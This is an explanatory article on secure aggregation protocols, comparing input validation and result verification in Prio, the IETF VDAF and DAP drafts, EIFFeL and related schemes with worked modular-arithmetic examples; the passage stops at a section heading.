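# Input validation and result verification in secure aggregation: why protocols usually provide only one

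## What secure aggregation hides, and the two ways its total can be wrong

Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that let a server learn the sum of many participants' private numbers without learning any individual number. Each participant masks its number before sending it, and the masks cancel when the server adds everything up. Secure aggregation is a special case of secure multi-party computation, in which parties who do not trust one another compute a joint result while keeping their inputs private.

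The clients are the participants who hold the private numbers, such as phones, browsers or hospitals. A server collects their disguised inputs and computes the total, though some designs split this job among several servers with different owners. The recipient is whoever relies on the total. This is often the company that runs the server, but it can also be the clients, or outsiders for whom the operator publishes the total, as a statistics office does. Distinguishing the recipient from the server is useful because a wrong total harms the recipient, and a server does not need protection from its own arithmetic.

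One large use of secure aggregation is collecting usage statistics. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification from the research arm of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, gives the example of an app that offers health information. The operator wants to know which parts of the app people use most, but one user's record could show that this person is reading up on a particular illness. Totals are enough for the operator's purpose. Averages, standard deviations and histograms can also be computed from sums. For a histogram of age groups, each client sends a list of zeros with a single 1 in the slot for its own group, and the sum of the lists is the histogram.

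The other large use is federated learning, a way of training one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The server sends out the current model, each client computes an update from its own data, and the server averages the updates and starts again. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) considers a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. A single phone's update can reveal what its owner typed, because common network designs contain at least one parameter per vocabulary word that changes only if the user typed that word. If the server sees only the sum over ten thousand phones, for example, it learns that at least one of their owners typed the word, but not who. Hospitals have similar reasons to hide individual updates. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical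 EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) simulates up to 70 institutions that train a shared model on recordings of brain activity. Every client in that setting is also a recipient, because every client uses the result.

### Three clients, counting modulo 100

The simplest protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues describe works for numbers small enough to do by hand. Three clients hold the inputs 3, 5 and 4, and a public rule says that every input must lie between 0 and 10. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count: 112 becomes 12, and −91 becomes 9. Each pair of clients privately agrees on a random number, a mask. The client with the lower number adds the mask to its input and the other client subtracts it. Suppose clients 1 and 2 draw 40, clients 1 and 3 draw 25, and clients 2 and 3 draw 70. Then:

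- client 1 sends 3 + 40 + 25 = 68;
- client 2 sends 5 − 40 + 70 = 35;
- client 3 sends 4 − 25 − 70 = −91, which is 9.

The server adds 68, 35 and 9 to get 112, and keeps the last two digits, 12. This is the sum of 3, 5 and 4, because each mask was added once and subtracted once.

The server cannot recover the inputs from 68, 35 and 9, because any three inputs that add up to 12 could have produced these messages under some choice of masks. For example, the inputs 5, 5 and 2 would produce them under the masks 40, 23 and 70. All the masks were equally likely, so the messages reveal nothing about the inputs except their sum.

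Secure aggregation reveals the sum, which can expose individual inputs. A sum over one client is that client's input. If clients 1 and 2 collude with the server, they can subtract 3 and 5 from 12 and recover the remaining input, 4. Masking cannot prevent this. The usual remedy is differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to the result so that no one person's contribution stands out. Barnes and colleagues treat it as a complement to secure aggregation, since each closes a leak that the other leaves open.

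This bare version also fails if a client drops out. If client 3 loses its connection after the masks are in place, the server adds 68 and 35 and gets 3 instead of 8, because nothing cancels the masks 25 and 70. Phones drop out often, and much of the machinery in practical protocols exists to remove these leftover masks safely.

### A bad input and a false total

Suppose client 3 breaks the rule and submits 54. After masking, it sends 59 instead of 9, and the server can't tell that anything is wrong because both numbers look random. The total becomes 62. Three valid inputs cannot add up to more than 30, so a server that checks the total would know that something had gone wrong, but not which client was responsible. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, relied on this in the fuller version of their protocol, in which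 the server would spot an obviously malformed result and run the round again with other clients. They also recognized that this remedy has limits. If client 3 had submitted 20, the total would have been 28, which is within the valid range. If it had submitted 94, which is equivalent to −6 modulo 100, the total would have been 2, less than the honest clients' combined contribution. In federated learning, such submissions can be deliberate attempts to damage or steer the model, which researchers call poisoning.

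The server can spoil the total with less effort. The clients send 68, 35 and 9, and the server adds them correctly in private but announces 30. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) lists possible motives: saving resources by skipping part of the computation, planting a backdoor in the shared model (a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger), or drawing private information out of the clients with crafted results. With only three clients, one of them might detect the false total. Client 1's own value is 3, so the other two would have to contribute 27 between them, and their combined limit is 20. But none of the three could rule out an announced total of 20 this way, and with thousands of clients this kind of check doesn't help.

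The obvious defence against the 54 is a range check, which tests each input against the rule while keeping the input hidden. For long vectors, the rule is often a norm bound, which limits the vector's overall length or its largest entry. Such tests are called input validation. A range check rejects the 54, the 20 and the 94, but it doesn't catch the false 30, because the inputs behind it were 3, 5 and 4, which all pass.

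Catching the 30 requires result verification, which checks that the announced total is the sum of what the clients submitted. In a simplified version of the method in Zhou's scheme, the clients share a multiplier, say 7, that the server does not know. Each client multiplies its input by 7, modulo 100, to get a tag. The tags are 21, 35 and 28, which add up to 84. A client that receives the total 12 computes 12 × 7 = 84 and accepts it. A client that receives 30 computes 30 × 7 = 210, which is 10 modulo 100, and rejects it. The server must not be able to tamper with the tags, so Zhou splits them between two servers, while Rajabi and Toorani have a separate notary add them up.

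The clients also accept the total in the round where client 3 submitted 54. Client 3's tag is 54 × 7 = 378, which is 78 modulo 100. The three tags add up to 134, or 34, and the total of 62 gives 62 × 7 = 434, which is also 34. The test checks only whether 62 is the true sum of the numbers submitted, and it is.

| What happens | Announced total | Range check on inputs | Check of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
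| Everyone is honest | 12 | passes | passes |
| Client 3 submits 54 | 62 | fails | passes |
| The server announces 30 | 30 | passes | fails |
| Client 3 holds 4 and submits 10 | 18 | passes | passes |

Neither check catches the lie in the bottom row, because no cryptographic test can tell that client 3's real number was 4. Input validation only limits the damage. By lying within the rule, client 3 can raise the total by at most 6 or lower it by at most 4. Cryptographers use "robustness" to mean that bad clients may contribute false values, but only values that an honest client could also have sent.

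### Checking numbers that nobody may see

Anyone who can see the value 54 can easily check whether it is in range, but secure aggregation is designed to hide that value. *PRoVeFL* (2026), a design that tries to combine all these protections, notes that hiding clients' updates can also make the malicious ones harder to identify. Most schemes deal with this through some mixture of commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and secret sharing.

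A commitment works like a sealed envelope. A client publishes a value that conceals its number, and can later open it to show that number but no other. These two properties are usually called hiding and binding (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026, *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*). Some commitments can be added together without being opened, so anyone can combine commitments to 3, 5 and 4 into a commitment to 12. If the server then announces a total of 30, it won't match the combined commitment. Many schemes that let clients check the server use homomorphic hashes, short fingerprints that add up in the same way, for a similar purpose.

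A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a hidden value satisfies a statement without revealing anything else about the value. Client 3 could prove to the server that the number in its envelope lies between 0 and 10 without revealing that it is 4. If the client had sealed 54 in the envelope, it would have had no realistic chance of producing a proof that the server accepts. The idea dates from the 1980s, and by 2019, when the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* appeared, the most compact proofs took up only hundreds of bytes and a verifier could check them in milliseconds, however large the statement. Producing the proof is the harder part, and in input validation that work falls to the client, which may be a phone.

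Secret sharing splits a value into pieces so that too few of them reveal nothing about it. Client 3 can split its 4 into 61 and 43, which add up to 104, or 4 modulo 100, and give one piece to each of two servers. Either piece alone is a random number. If every client does this, each server adds up the pieces it holds, and the two subtotals add up to 12, with no need for masks. Prio, a system the IETF draft builds on, starts from this kind of sharing. Other kinds need only a certain number of the pieces to recover the value, such as any 67 out of 100. Single-server protocols use them to recover from dropouts by having clients hold pieces of one another's masking secrets, so that the survivors can hand over the pieces that belong to a client who has dropped out. Secret sharing alone doesn't check inputs because, as Barnes and colleagues point out, nobody can tell the pieces of a valid measurement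 from the pieces of an invalid one. If client 3 split 54 into 61 and 93, each server would still see a random number.

### Which guarantee, against whom

Cryptographers classify dishonest parties by how far they will depart from the protocol. A semi-honest party, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn private inputs from everything it receives. In the example, a semi-honest server adds correctly and announces 12, but keeps 68, 35 and 9 and tries to work out the inputs from them. A malicious party may do anything. It can submit 54, announce 30, stop responding partway through, or send conflicting messages to different clients. Corrupt parties may also collude by sharing information and coordinating their actions.

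A malicious server therefore endangers privacy as well as the total. Suppose it has received client 3's message but tells the other clients that client 3 has dropped out. They then help reconstruct client 3's masks, and in a poorly designed protocol the server can remove those masks from the message it already holds. Bonawitz and colleagues prevented this attack in 2017 by adding a second mask for every client and a round in which clients sign the list of survivors. Their defence protects the inputs but does not ensure that the server reports the right sum.

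It helps to distinguish three guarantees. Privacy means nobody learns more about an honest client's input than the total reveals. Valid inputs means every number in the sum obeys the public rule. Correct total means the announced figure is the sum of the submitted numbers. A protocol can provide each guarantee against a different set of corrupt parties, or not at all, and the phrase "secure against a malicious server" leaves unclear which guarantee is meant.

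In many papers, malicious security means privacy alone. In *Distributed HDMM*, Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues (2025) present a protocol for answering statistical queries over scattered data, which they describe in the abstract as "secure in the context of a malicious aggregator and malicious clients". They explain that a corrupt server still learns only the sum but can output any value, because in a single-server design nobody else produces the result. They acknowledge that this is weaker than the textbook definition of malicious security, which includes a correct output. They argue that it suits the usual deployment, in which a large company gathers statistics about its customers for its own business and so wants the right answer, while the customers mainly want to keep their data from the company. This argument is fair when the company is the recipient, but weaker for the official statistics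 that open their paper, because researchers and policymakers rely on those figures but don't compute them. Sedimo and colleagues leave bad inputs to existing validation schemes that a deployer could add.

The 2017 protocol is similar. Bonawitz and colleagues prove it secure against active adversaries, but they state that this proof covers only the privacy of honest users' inputs. They left zero-knowledge range proofs to future work because, with the best technique they knew, a single proof would have required more resources than the whole protocol.

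Barnes and colleagues guarantee privacy even if an attacker controls the party that receives the result, some of the clients and some of the servers, as long as one server is honest. Their guarantee about inputs holds only if the attacker controls no one but clients. They warn that a dishonest server can change the result undetected by altering its own subtotal. In the two-server version of the example, a server that adds 18 to its subtotal raises the total from 12 to 30.

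Zhou's scheme, by contrast, lets clients detect a forged total even if either of its two servers is malicious. But it assumes that the clients are semi-honest, on the ground that they are typically banks or hospitals, and the check works only if no server colludes with a client. A colluding client could submit the difference between the true total and the false one as its own input, and every tag would match. This collusion breaks the correctness of the total but not privacy, so even within one protocol the two guarantees hold against different attackers.

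| Protocol | Privacy holds against | Valid inputs | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues, 2017 | a malicious server colluding with fewer than a third of the clients | no check | no check |
| Barnes and colleagues | the recipient, some clients and all but one of the servers | enforced against malicious clients if the servers are honest | no check |
| Zhou | one malicious server colluding with some clients | no check | enforced against one malicious server that colludes with nobody |
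| Rajabi and Toorani, strongest variant | a malicious server | no check | checked with a notary, for the set of clients that the server declares |

### Two meanings of "verifiable"

The word "verifiable" is used for both kinds of check. Barnes and colleagues call their protocols verifiable aggregation functions because the servers can detect and remove an invalid measurement, such as a number above 10 where the rule allows 1 to 10. Earlier authors called this property robustness. In the federated learning literature, "verifiable aggregation" normally means that clients can check the server's total, and Zhou's title uses the word in that sense. A reader who applies one literature's meaning to the other will think a protocol has the protection it lacks. The quickest way to tell which meaning applies is to see who runs the check. Servers check inputs, while clients or outside auditors usually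 check the total.

Some surveys use "verifiability" for both input validation and result verification. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists two purposes for it, letting the server prove its work to the clients and letting clients prove to the server that their inputs obey the rules. It also explains that the server's proof is harder to set up because a proof about the total concerns every client's inputs, while the client checking it is allowed to see only its own. A range proof concerns only the number held by the client making it.

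*Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) surveys the assumptions usually made in both kinds of work. Researchers who verify the server commonly assume that the clients are curious but upload honest values, while those who verify the clients commonly assume that the server is curious but follows the protocol. Four years later, Lesaignoux and colleagues still find that most authors handle the two problems separately. They add that the solutions cannot simply be combined, because many methods for filtering out bad updates sort and compare values, which takes a lot of computation to do, or to prove, on hidden data. *NFSA* (2026), a single-server protocol, discusses both a server that returns a wrong result and users who submit harmful updates. It proposes commitments that can be added together so that the server can prove its total, but it has only a coarse-grained check of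 users' inputs and leaves a finer one, based on zero-knowledge proofs, to future research.

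## Prio and the IETF drafts: servers that check clients and trust each other

The draft by Barnes and colleagues takes its basic design from Prio, a research system for collecting statistics from phones, cars and browsers. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) was designed to improve on two existing methods. In the first, used by Apple and Google, phones randomly flip some of their yes/no answers before sending them, which protects each user but makes the total less accurate. Suppose a vendor asks a million phones whether they have a sensitive app, each phone flips its answer with probability 0.49, and 1% really have the app. About a third of the time, the vendor will wrongly conclude that no phone has it. The second method splits each answer among several servers, which gives an exact total but lets a single client add any number to it. An app developer could use this to inflate an app's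 apparent popularity and get it onto the store's home page. Conventional zero-knowledge proofs would stop this, but checking them could increase the servers' workload by orders of magnitude.

Prio still splits each client's input among servers, and it adds a much more efficient proof that the input is valid. The servers can detect invalid inputs, but they rely on one another to add correctly.

Two draft specifications now aim to bring the design into general use. The draft by Barnes and colleagues, known as VDAF after its title, specifies the cryptography, including Prio3, the current version of Prio. Revision 22, dated 14 August 2026, has the consensus of the Crypto Forum Research Group and is intended as an Informational document, not a standard. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (DAP; Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies how clients and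 servers run such a scheme over the web. Revision 20, dated 21 October 2026, is on the IETF's standards track. It has working group consensus, but the IETF's tracker still lists open issues and a wait for another document on which DAP depends.

### The path of one report

Both drafts call the servers "aggregators" and the recipient the "collector". DAP uses exactly two aggregators, a Leader and a Helper. Suppose the operator of a health app wants to count the users who have a certain condition. Each client holds a number x, which is 1 if the user has the condition and 0 if not, and all arithmetic is modulo 97.

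1. The client splits x into two shares. If x is 1, it might choose 30 and 68, which add up to 98, or 1 modulo 97. It also writes a short proof that x obeys the rule and splits the proof in the same way. It encrypts one set of shares for each server and uploads both sets to the Leader, which forwards the Helper's set but can't read or alter it.
2. Each server does a calculation on its own shares and sends the other a short message. Together the messages show whether x obeys the rule.
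3. If the test fails, both servers drop the report. If it passes, each server adds its share of x to a running subtotal.
4. Once the batch holds enough reports, each server sends its subtotal to the collector, which adds the two.

The servers also refuse to count a report twice or to reopen a batch after the collector has received its total. Otherwise the collector could compare two totals that differ by one report and work out what that report contained.

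### Checking a number that neither server knows

The rule that x is 0 or 1 can be written as x(x − 1) = 0. Because 97 is prime, this product is 0 modulo 97 only if one of its factors is. If a client sends 50, the product is 50 × 49 = 2450, which is 25 modulo 97, so the servers should reject the input.

Neither server can do this multiplication alone. If the client splits 50 into 12 and 38, the square of 50 includes the term 2 × 12 × 38, which requires both shares. Without communicating, the servers can add hidden numbers or multiply them by a known constant, but they can't multiply two hidden numbers together. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh have the client do the multiplication, since it knows x, and have the servers check the result.

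In a simplified version of the Prio3 proof, the client first draws two random numbers, say 10 and 20, to use as blinds. It then takes the straight line that has the value 10 at position 0 and the value x = 50 at position 1, which is f(t) = 10 + 40t. A second line has the value 20 at position 0 and x − 1 = 49 at position 1, so g(t) = 20 + 29t. Multiplying the lines gives, modulo 97,

h(t) = f(t) × g(t) = 6 + 23t + 93t².

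At position 1 this polynomial equals x(x − 1). The proof consists of five numbers: the blinds 10 and 20 and the coefficients 6, 23 and 93. Each server receives a share of every number.

Evaluating f, g or h at a known position takes only additions and multiplications by constants, so each server can do it on its shares. The servers compute and exchange their shares of h(1), which add up to 6 + 23 + 93 = 122, or 25 modulo 97. A valid x would have given 0, so the servers drop the report.

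A cheating client could send a false h, replacing 93 with 68 so that h(1) = 6 + 23 + 68 = 97, which is 0 modulo 97. The servers therefore run another test at a position the client can't predict, say 5. They combine their shares and get f(5) = 16 and g(5) = 68, whose product is 1088, or 21 modulo 97. The false h gives 75 there, so the servers reject the report.

Revealing f(5) doesn't expose x, because f(5) is 5x minus 4 times the client's first blind, and the random blind makes the result random too. But f(1) is x itself, so Barnes and colleagues forbid testing at the positions the client used to build its lines.

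The forger can still get lucky. The true and the forged h differ by a polynomial of degree at most 2, which can be zero at no more than two positions. If the servers choose at random among the 95 positions other than 0 and 1, the forgery survives with probability at most 2/95, or about 2%. For the original Prio, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh prove a general bound on this probability, which cryptographers call the soundness error:

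soundness error ≤ (2M + 1) / |F|.

M is the number of multiplications of hidden numbers that the rule requires, and |F| is the number of different values in the field used for the arithmetic. In the example M is 1 and |F| is 97, so the bound is 3/97, slightly looser than 2/95 because the original proof has an extra safeguard that raises the degree of the polynomial by one. For simple counts, Prio3 uses a field of about 2⁶⁴ values, and the same formula would give a cheating client about one chance in six billion billion.

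### From SNIPs to Prio3

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh called their proofs secret-shared non-interactive proofs, or SNIPs. Prio3 replaces them with fully linear proofs, from a 2019 paper by Boneh and others. In a fully linear proof, the verifier uses only weighted sums of the input and the proof, so servers can compute those sums on their shares and add the results. A SNIP includes three extra random numbers, which let the servers multiply f and g at the test position without revealing either value. In Prio3, the servers instead reveal the two blinded values and multiply them openly.

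Prio3 shortens the proof much more when a client reports many values. A survey with 434 yes/no questions needs 434 tests of the form x(x − 1) = 0. The polynomial in a SNIP then has 869 coefficients, and the blinds and extra numbers bring the proof to 874 numbers. Prio3 instead weights the 434 tests by powers of random numbers, adds them up in groups of about 21, and treats each group as one step of the proof. By the length formula in Barnes and colleagues' draft, its proof has 105 numbers.

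The grouping gives clients a new way to cheat. To avoid an extra round of messages, the client derives the random weights from its own shares, so a cheating client can try different shares on its own computer until the weights happen to hide its invalid value. Barnes and colleagues therefore require a field of about 2¹²⁸ values wherever the weights come from the client, or at least three separate proofs in the smaller field.

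The same test handles larger ranges. Suppose the rule allows whole numbers from 0 to 10, as it did for the three clients with 3, 5 and 4. In Prio3 the client writes its number as a sum of some of the weights 1, 2, 4 and 3, using a 0 or 1 to show whether it includes each weight. The number 4 becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, and 10 becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. The servers check that every entry is 0 or 1, then calculate the number from their shares. A client can't submit 54 because the weights add up to only 10.

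For a histogram, the servers check that every entry in the client's list is 0 or 1 and that the entries add up to 1. The method works only for statistics that can be computed from a sum of short encodings. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh prove that no short encoding can yield an exact median.

The check requires little communication or computation. A Prio3 report for a simple count takes 80 bytes before encryption and headers: 48 for the Leader and a 32-byte seed from which the Helper generates its shares. To check the report, each server produces a 32-byte message. In the 2017 experiments, Prio ran on five servers around the world and was 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy, while a system that used conventional zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower. A client needed 26 milliseconds of computation for the 434-question survey, and the servers spent less than 2 milliseconds on each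 submission on average.

### A server that adds 20

Suppose the servers have accepted 60 reports, 22 of them from users who have the condition. The Leader's subtotal is 71 and the Helper's is 48. The collector adds them and gets 119, which is 22 modulo 97.

Now the Leader adds 20 to its subtotal and sends 91. The collector computes 91 + 48 = 139, which is 42 modulo 97. Neither number looks wrong, because the count can be anything from 0 to 60 and a subtotal of random shares can be anything from 0 to 96. The Helper can't detect the change because it never sees the Leader's shares. The clients' proofs don't help because they cover only individual reports, which the servers have already checked. If a client had added 20, the servers would have caught it, since 20 × 19 = 380, which is 89 modulo 97, not 0.

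Geoghegan and colleagues begin DAP's list of attacks outside its threat model with a server changing the result "by an arbitrary amount". They write that a server can do this by sending a wrong subtotal, leaving out reports, or interfering with the test of a single report. DAP guarantees a correct result only if both servers follow the protocol.

In DAP, the Helper checks the number of reports in the batch and a checksum of their identifiers against the Leader's figures before it releases its subtotal. This can reveal that the two servers counted different reports, but not that one of them added wrongly.

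Differential privacy makes the servers' subtotals harder to verify. Geoghegan and colleagues describe a simple way to provide it, in which each server adds random noise to its subtotal. The collector therefore expects subtotals to be slightly off. Even if it could test them against the clients' shares, it would also need proof that each server had drawn its noise honestly.

### One honest server for privacy, all of them for the check

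Like the VDAF draft, Prio protects privacy as long as one server is honest, but its input check works only if every server is honest.

One corrupt server can defeat the check in several ways. In Prio3, the servers derive the test position from a shared secret key, and one of them can leak the key to a client. If the client in the example knows that the test position is 5, it can send the coefficients 6, 16 and 75. The forged polynomial is 0 at position 1 and 21 at position 5, so both tests pass and the servers add 50 to the total. A corrupt server can also add 1 to its share of h(1) for an honest report, which changes the combined value from 0 to 1 and makes both servers drop the report. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh describe this as a selective denial-of-service attack on the honest client.

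Adding servers strengthens privacy but weakens correctness. With five servers, an attacker must corrupt all five to read individual inputs, but only one to falsify the total. Barnes and colleagues suggest that operators might use more than two servers in case some become corrupt during a collection. This protects clients, but it also gives the collector more servers whose arithmetic it can't check. DAP avoids the choice by fixing the number of servers at two.

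A server that can influence which reports count can also weaken privacy, because the privacy guarantee doesn't cover what the total reveals. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that the Leader could fill a batch with reports whose contents it already knows. If it made up 59 of the 60 reports, it can work out the remaining one from the total. DAP's minimum batch size doesn't prevent this because the fake reports count towards the minimum. Possible defences include client authentication, proxies that hide who sent each report, and noise.

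### When it is reasonable to trust the servers

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh considered protecting the total against malicious servers but decided against it, mainly because it would weaken privacy and reduce performance. For example, if the protocol had to deliver a total even when one server misbehaved, the remaining servers would need enough information to recover the total without that server, and they could then recover a single client's input in the same way. Only detecting a false total is less demanding, and later multi-server designs such as Mario attempt it.

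They also point out that a deployment may have millions of clients but only a handful of servers, in fixed locations and with known administrators, so an operator could remove a faulty server by ordinary means. This argument is persuasive for a server that crashes or rejects everything, but weaker for one that quietly turns 22 into 42, because the operator has to notice a fault before it can remove the server responsible.

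The stronger argument concerns incentives, and resembles the one Sedimo and colleagues make for a single server run by a company that wants the right answer. According to Barnes and colleagues, clients trust the servers not to collude, and collectors trust them to run the protocol correctly. The collector may also run one of the servers. A company that collects statistics about its own app can therefore be both the collector and the Leader, and choose an outside organisation as the Helper. Its main worry is the clients, because anyone can install the app, modify it and send whatever they like. Input validation protects the company against such clients, while secret sharing keeps it from seeing individual users' data.

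As with official statistics, the argument fails when the recipient runs neither server, and the drafts give such a recipient no way to check the arithmetic.

Even when the servers are honest, input validation limits the effect of each report but not how many reports an attacker can send. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of a survey of people's heights that accepts values from 80 to 250 centimetres. A client can't report a height of 400, but it can distort the average by submitting many false reports of 250. DAP allows operators to authenticate clients and limit how many reports each one sends. It doesn't require this, because an app without user accounts has no obvious way to identify its clients.

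Some operators may not need the input check. Barnes and colleagues also define a simpler kind of scheme, the distributed aggregation function, in which servers add up shares without testing them. It is easier to deploy because the servers don't have to exchange messages about each report. Barnes and colleagues advise against it for most applications, since one malicious client could ruin the total. But they accept that it may be reasonable to assume that no client is malicious if the client software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that shields a program from the rest of the device. The proof would then be unnecessary, but the servers' subtotals would remain unchecked unless the servers also ran in such hardware, as they do in some other systems.

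### Who has used it

Mozilla, an early adopter, began testing Prio in Firefox in 2018 and later used it in Origin Telemetry to count the tracking sites that the browser blocked. In 2024 it shipped an experimental Firefox feature that measured the effect of advertisements through DAP. It worked on this with the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit that runs the free certificate service Let's Encrypt. Engineers from ISRG and Cloudflare helped write both drafts.

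During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google used Prio to gather statistics from their exposure-notification system, which warned phone users who had been near an infected person. Each phone split its data between a server run by ISRG and one run by the US National Cancer Institute, and public health authorities received the totals. In 2023, Apple researchers proposed a design that combines additive secret sharing with anonymous uploads, so that servers can total the data from a random subset of devices without learning which ones took part.

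The health authorities received the totals but ran neither of the servers that added up the shares. Prio protected their figures from tampered phones, but they relied on both institutions running the servers to add correctly. The risk was modest because both were public-interest organisations with no obvious motive to falsify the figures, although a software error in either server, like fraud, could have changed a total undetected.

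## EIFFeL: the argument that a server has no reason to accept bad inputs

Prio needs at least two servers that don't collude, but a company that trains a model on its users' data usually has only its own servers. In *EIFFeL*, Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021) considered a second server unrealistic for federated learning. If Meta, where some of them worked, ran one server, a company like Google would have to run the other and do half the computation, and it would have little reason to unless it also wanted the model. Their system, presented at a security conference in November 2022, adapts Prio's secret-shared proofs to a single server by having the clients check one another.

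EIFFeL calls its goal secure aggregation with verified inputs. The total must include every honest client's input and no invalid ones. Nobody may learn anything about an honest client's input except that it is valid and whatever the honest clients' total reveals.

For privacy, EIFFeL assumes a malicious server that may break any rule and collude with the malicious clients to uncover an honest client's update. For the validity of the inputs, it assumes an honest server.

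### Two ways to cheat on the inputs

EIFFeL justifies the second assumption by considering what a dishonest server could do to the input check. The server could reject an honest client's valid input or accept a malicious client's invalid one.

Suppose the rule again allows numbers from 0 to 10. Three honest clients submit 3, 5 and 4, and a fourth client submits 54. If the server throws out the 4, the client that sent it can prove to the others that its input passed the test. They all then stop cooperating before the server gets a total. EIFFeL can't stop the server from trying to exclude an honest client, but the server gains nothing by trying.

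If the server accepts the invalid input 54, the total becomes 66 instead of 12. EIFFeL has no defence against this. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one because the server runs the check to get valid inputs, so accepting an invalid one "is at odds with the server's goal".

### Clients that check one another

In Prio, each client splits its number into pieces, and the servers need all of them to recover it. One wrong piece spoils the result, and nobody can tell which piece was wrong. That risk is tolerable with two reputable servers, but not when the checkers are 100 phones, some of them malicious. EIFFeL instead uses Shamir's secret sharing, in which a few of the pieces are enough to recover the number.

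Suppose there are seven clients, at most one of them malicious, and all arithmetic is modulo 97. To share the number 1, client 1 picks a random line that has the value 1 at position 0, such as 1 + 20t. It gives clients 2 to 7 the line's values at positions 2 to 7, which are 41, 61, 81, 4, 24 and 44. Any two clients can together work out the line and recover the 1. A single client learns nothing about the number, because lines through its one point can have any value at position 0.

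The six clients report their pieces to the server, and client 5 lies by sending 50 instead of 4. The other five points still lie on one line. Any other line passes through at most two of the six points, so the server can find the right line, read off the 1 and ignore client 5. Trying every pair of points would be slow with many clients, so EIFFeL uses decoding methods for Reed–Solomon codes, the error-correcting codes that let a player read a scratched CD.

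To tolerate m malicious clients, EIFFeL replaces the line with a curve of degree m, which takes m + 1 points to determine. Decoding works if m is less than (n − 1)/3, rounded down, where n is the number of clients. With 100 clients, up to 32 can be malicious.

A full round goes as follows:

1. The server publishes the rule on a bulletin board. Each client splits its update, and a Prio-style proof that the update obeys the rule, into pieces for all the other clients. It encrypts the pieces and posts them on the board.
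2. Each client tests the pieces it receives. It then calculates its piece of a verdict on every other client's update and posts it. The verdict is 1 if the update is valid, like the number in the example.
3. The server decodes each verdict and publishes a list of the clients it has rejected. A client on the list can dispute its rejection by pointing to the pieces on the board.
4. If nobody raises a successful dispute, each remaining client adds up its pieces of the accepted updates and sends the result to the server, which decodes the total.

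The last step works because adding several curves gives another curve, whose value at position 0 is the sum of the hidden numbers.

A malicious client could also send pieces that don't all lie on one curve. To prevent this, every client publishes commitments to its curve, and the recipients test their pieces against them. A recipient with a bad piece flags the sender. If more than m clients flag the same sender, at least one of them is honest, so the server removes the sender. If m or fewer do, the flagged client must publish the disputed pieces so that anyone can test them, and the server removes the client if they are bad. This exposes at most m pieces of an honest client's update, and recovering the update takes m + 1.

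### Why removing a bad input is better than stopping

Some systems can detect a bad input but can't remove it. In RoFL, a 2021 system that uses range proofs, the last step cancels random values that all the clients contributed. If one input is invalid, the server can't produce a correct total from the rest and has to abandon the round. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) criticizes one version of a later system, ACORN, for the same problem.

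A single malicious client can then block every round it joins. The server could retry with different clients, as Bonawitz and colleagues suggested in 2017, but this works only if malicious clients are rare. If 1% of phones are malicious and the server picks 100 at random, about 63% of rounds will include at least one of them. If 10% are malicious, only about one round in 38,000 will have none.

EIFFeL removes the bad inputs and finishes the round with the others. A malicious client can't stop the round with a false dispute, because the pieces on the board show that its update failed. When between a third and a half of the clients are malicious, EIFFeL can still detect invalid inputs but can't remove them.

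### Speed and scale

The main experiment trained a model to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, with 10 malicious clients out of 100. The model became as accurate as one trained without poisoning, and each iteration took 2.4 seconds, including communication between data centres in Ohio and Oregon.

That time is for updates of only 1,000 numbers. The model had about 60,000 parameters, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compressed each update with a random projection, which roughly preserves lengths and angles, so a norm bound still works. They compressed less in a harder test, which used a model with 273,000 parameters and colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. There, an iteration took 20.5 seconds, each client transferred 132 megabytes, and compression reduced accuracy by about 7%.

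The number of clients is a bigger obstacle. Each client has to test a piece of every other client's update, and the test takes longer the more malicious clients the system must tolerate. The work for one client is therefore proportional to

m × n × d,

where d is the length of the update. If m is a fixed share of n, the work grows with the square of the number of clients. With 50 clients an iteration took 1.1 seconds, and with 250 it took 10.4. Ma and colleagues cite this growth as a reason for building Armadillo. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest dividing larger populations into groups of about 250, or having each client check only a few others.

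### When the server wants the total for itself

The incentive argument is strong when the server's owner receives the total. If Meta trains a model for its own products, a poisoned update damages those products, so Meta has no reason to accept it. Under this argument, clients also don't have to verify anything about the total.

But the argument is about what the server's owner wants, and someone else may control the machine. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026), a separate system with a similar name, assumes that an attacker may have taken over the server. Such an attacker could have reason to accept a bad input.

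A server that colludes with a client can also get a bad input past the check. Once the clients have posted their proofs, the server announces the position at which the verifiers will test them. If it picked the position in advance and told a malicious client, the client could forge a proof that passes, as in Prio3 when a server leaks the key. The forged proof would leave no evidence, whereas a server that ignored a failed verdict would leave some on the bulletin board, although the protocol doesn't ask anyone to look for it.

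The server also chooses the rule and can change it in every round. If it allowed only numbers from 0 to 4, it would exclude the honest client that holds 5, and that client couldn't dispute the decision. But because the rule is public, clients can see that it is unreasonable and refuse to take part.

### When other people rely on the total

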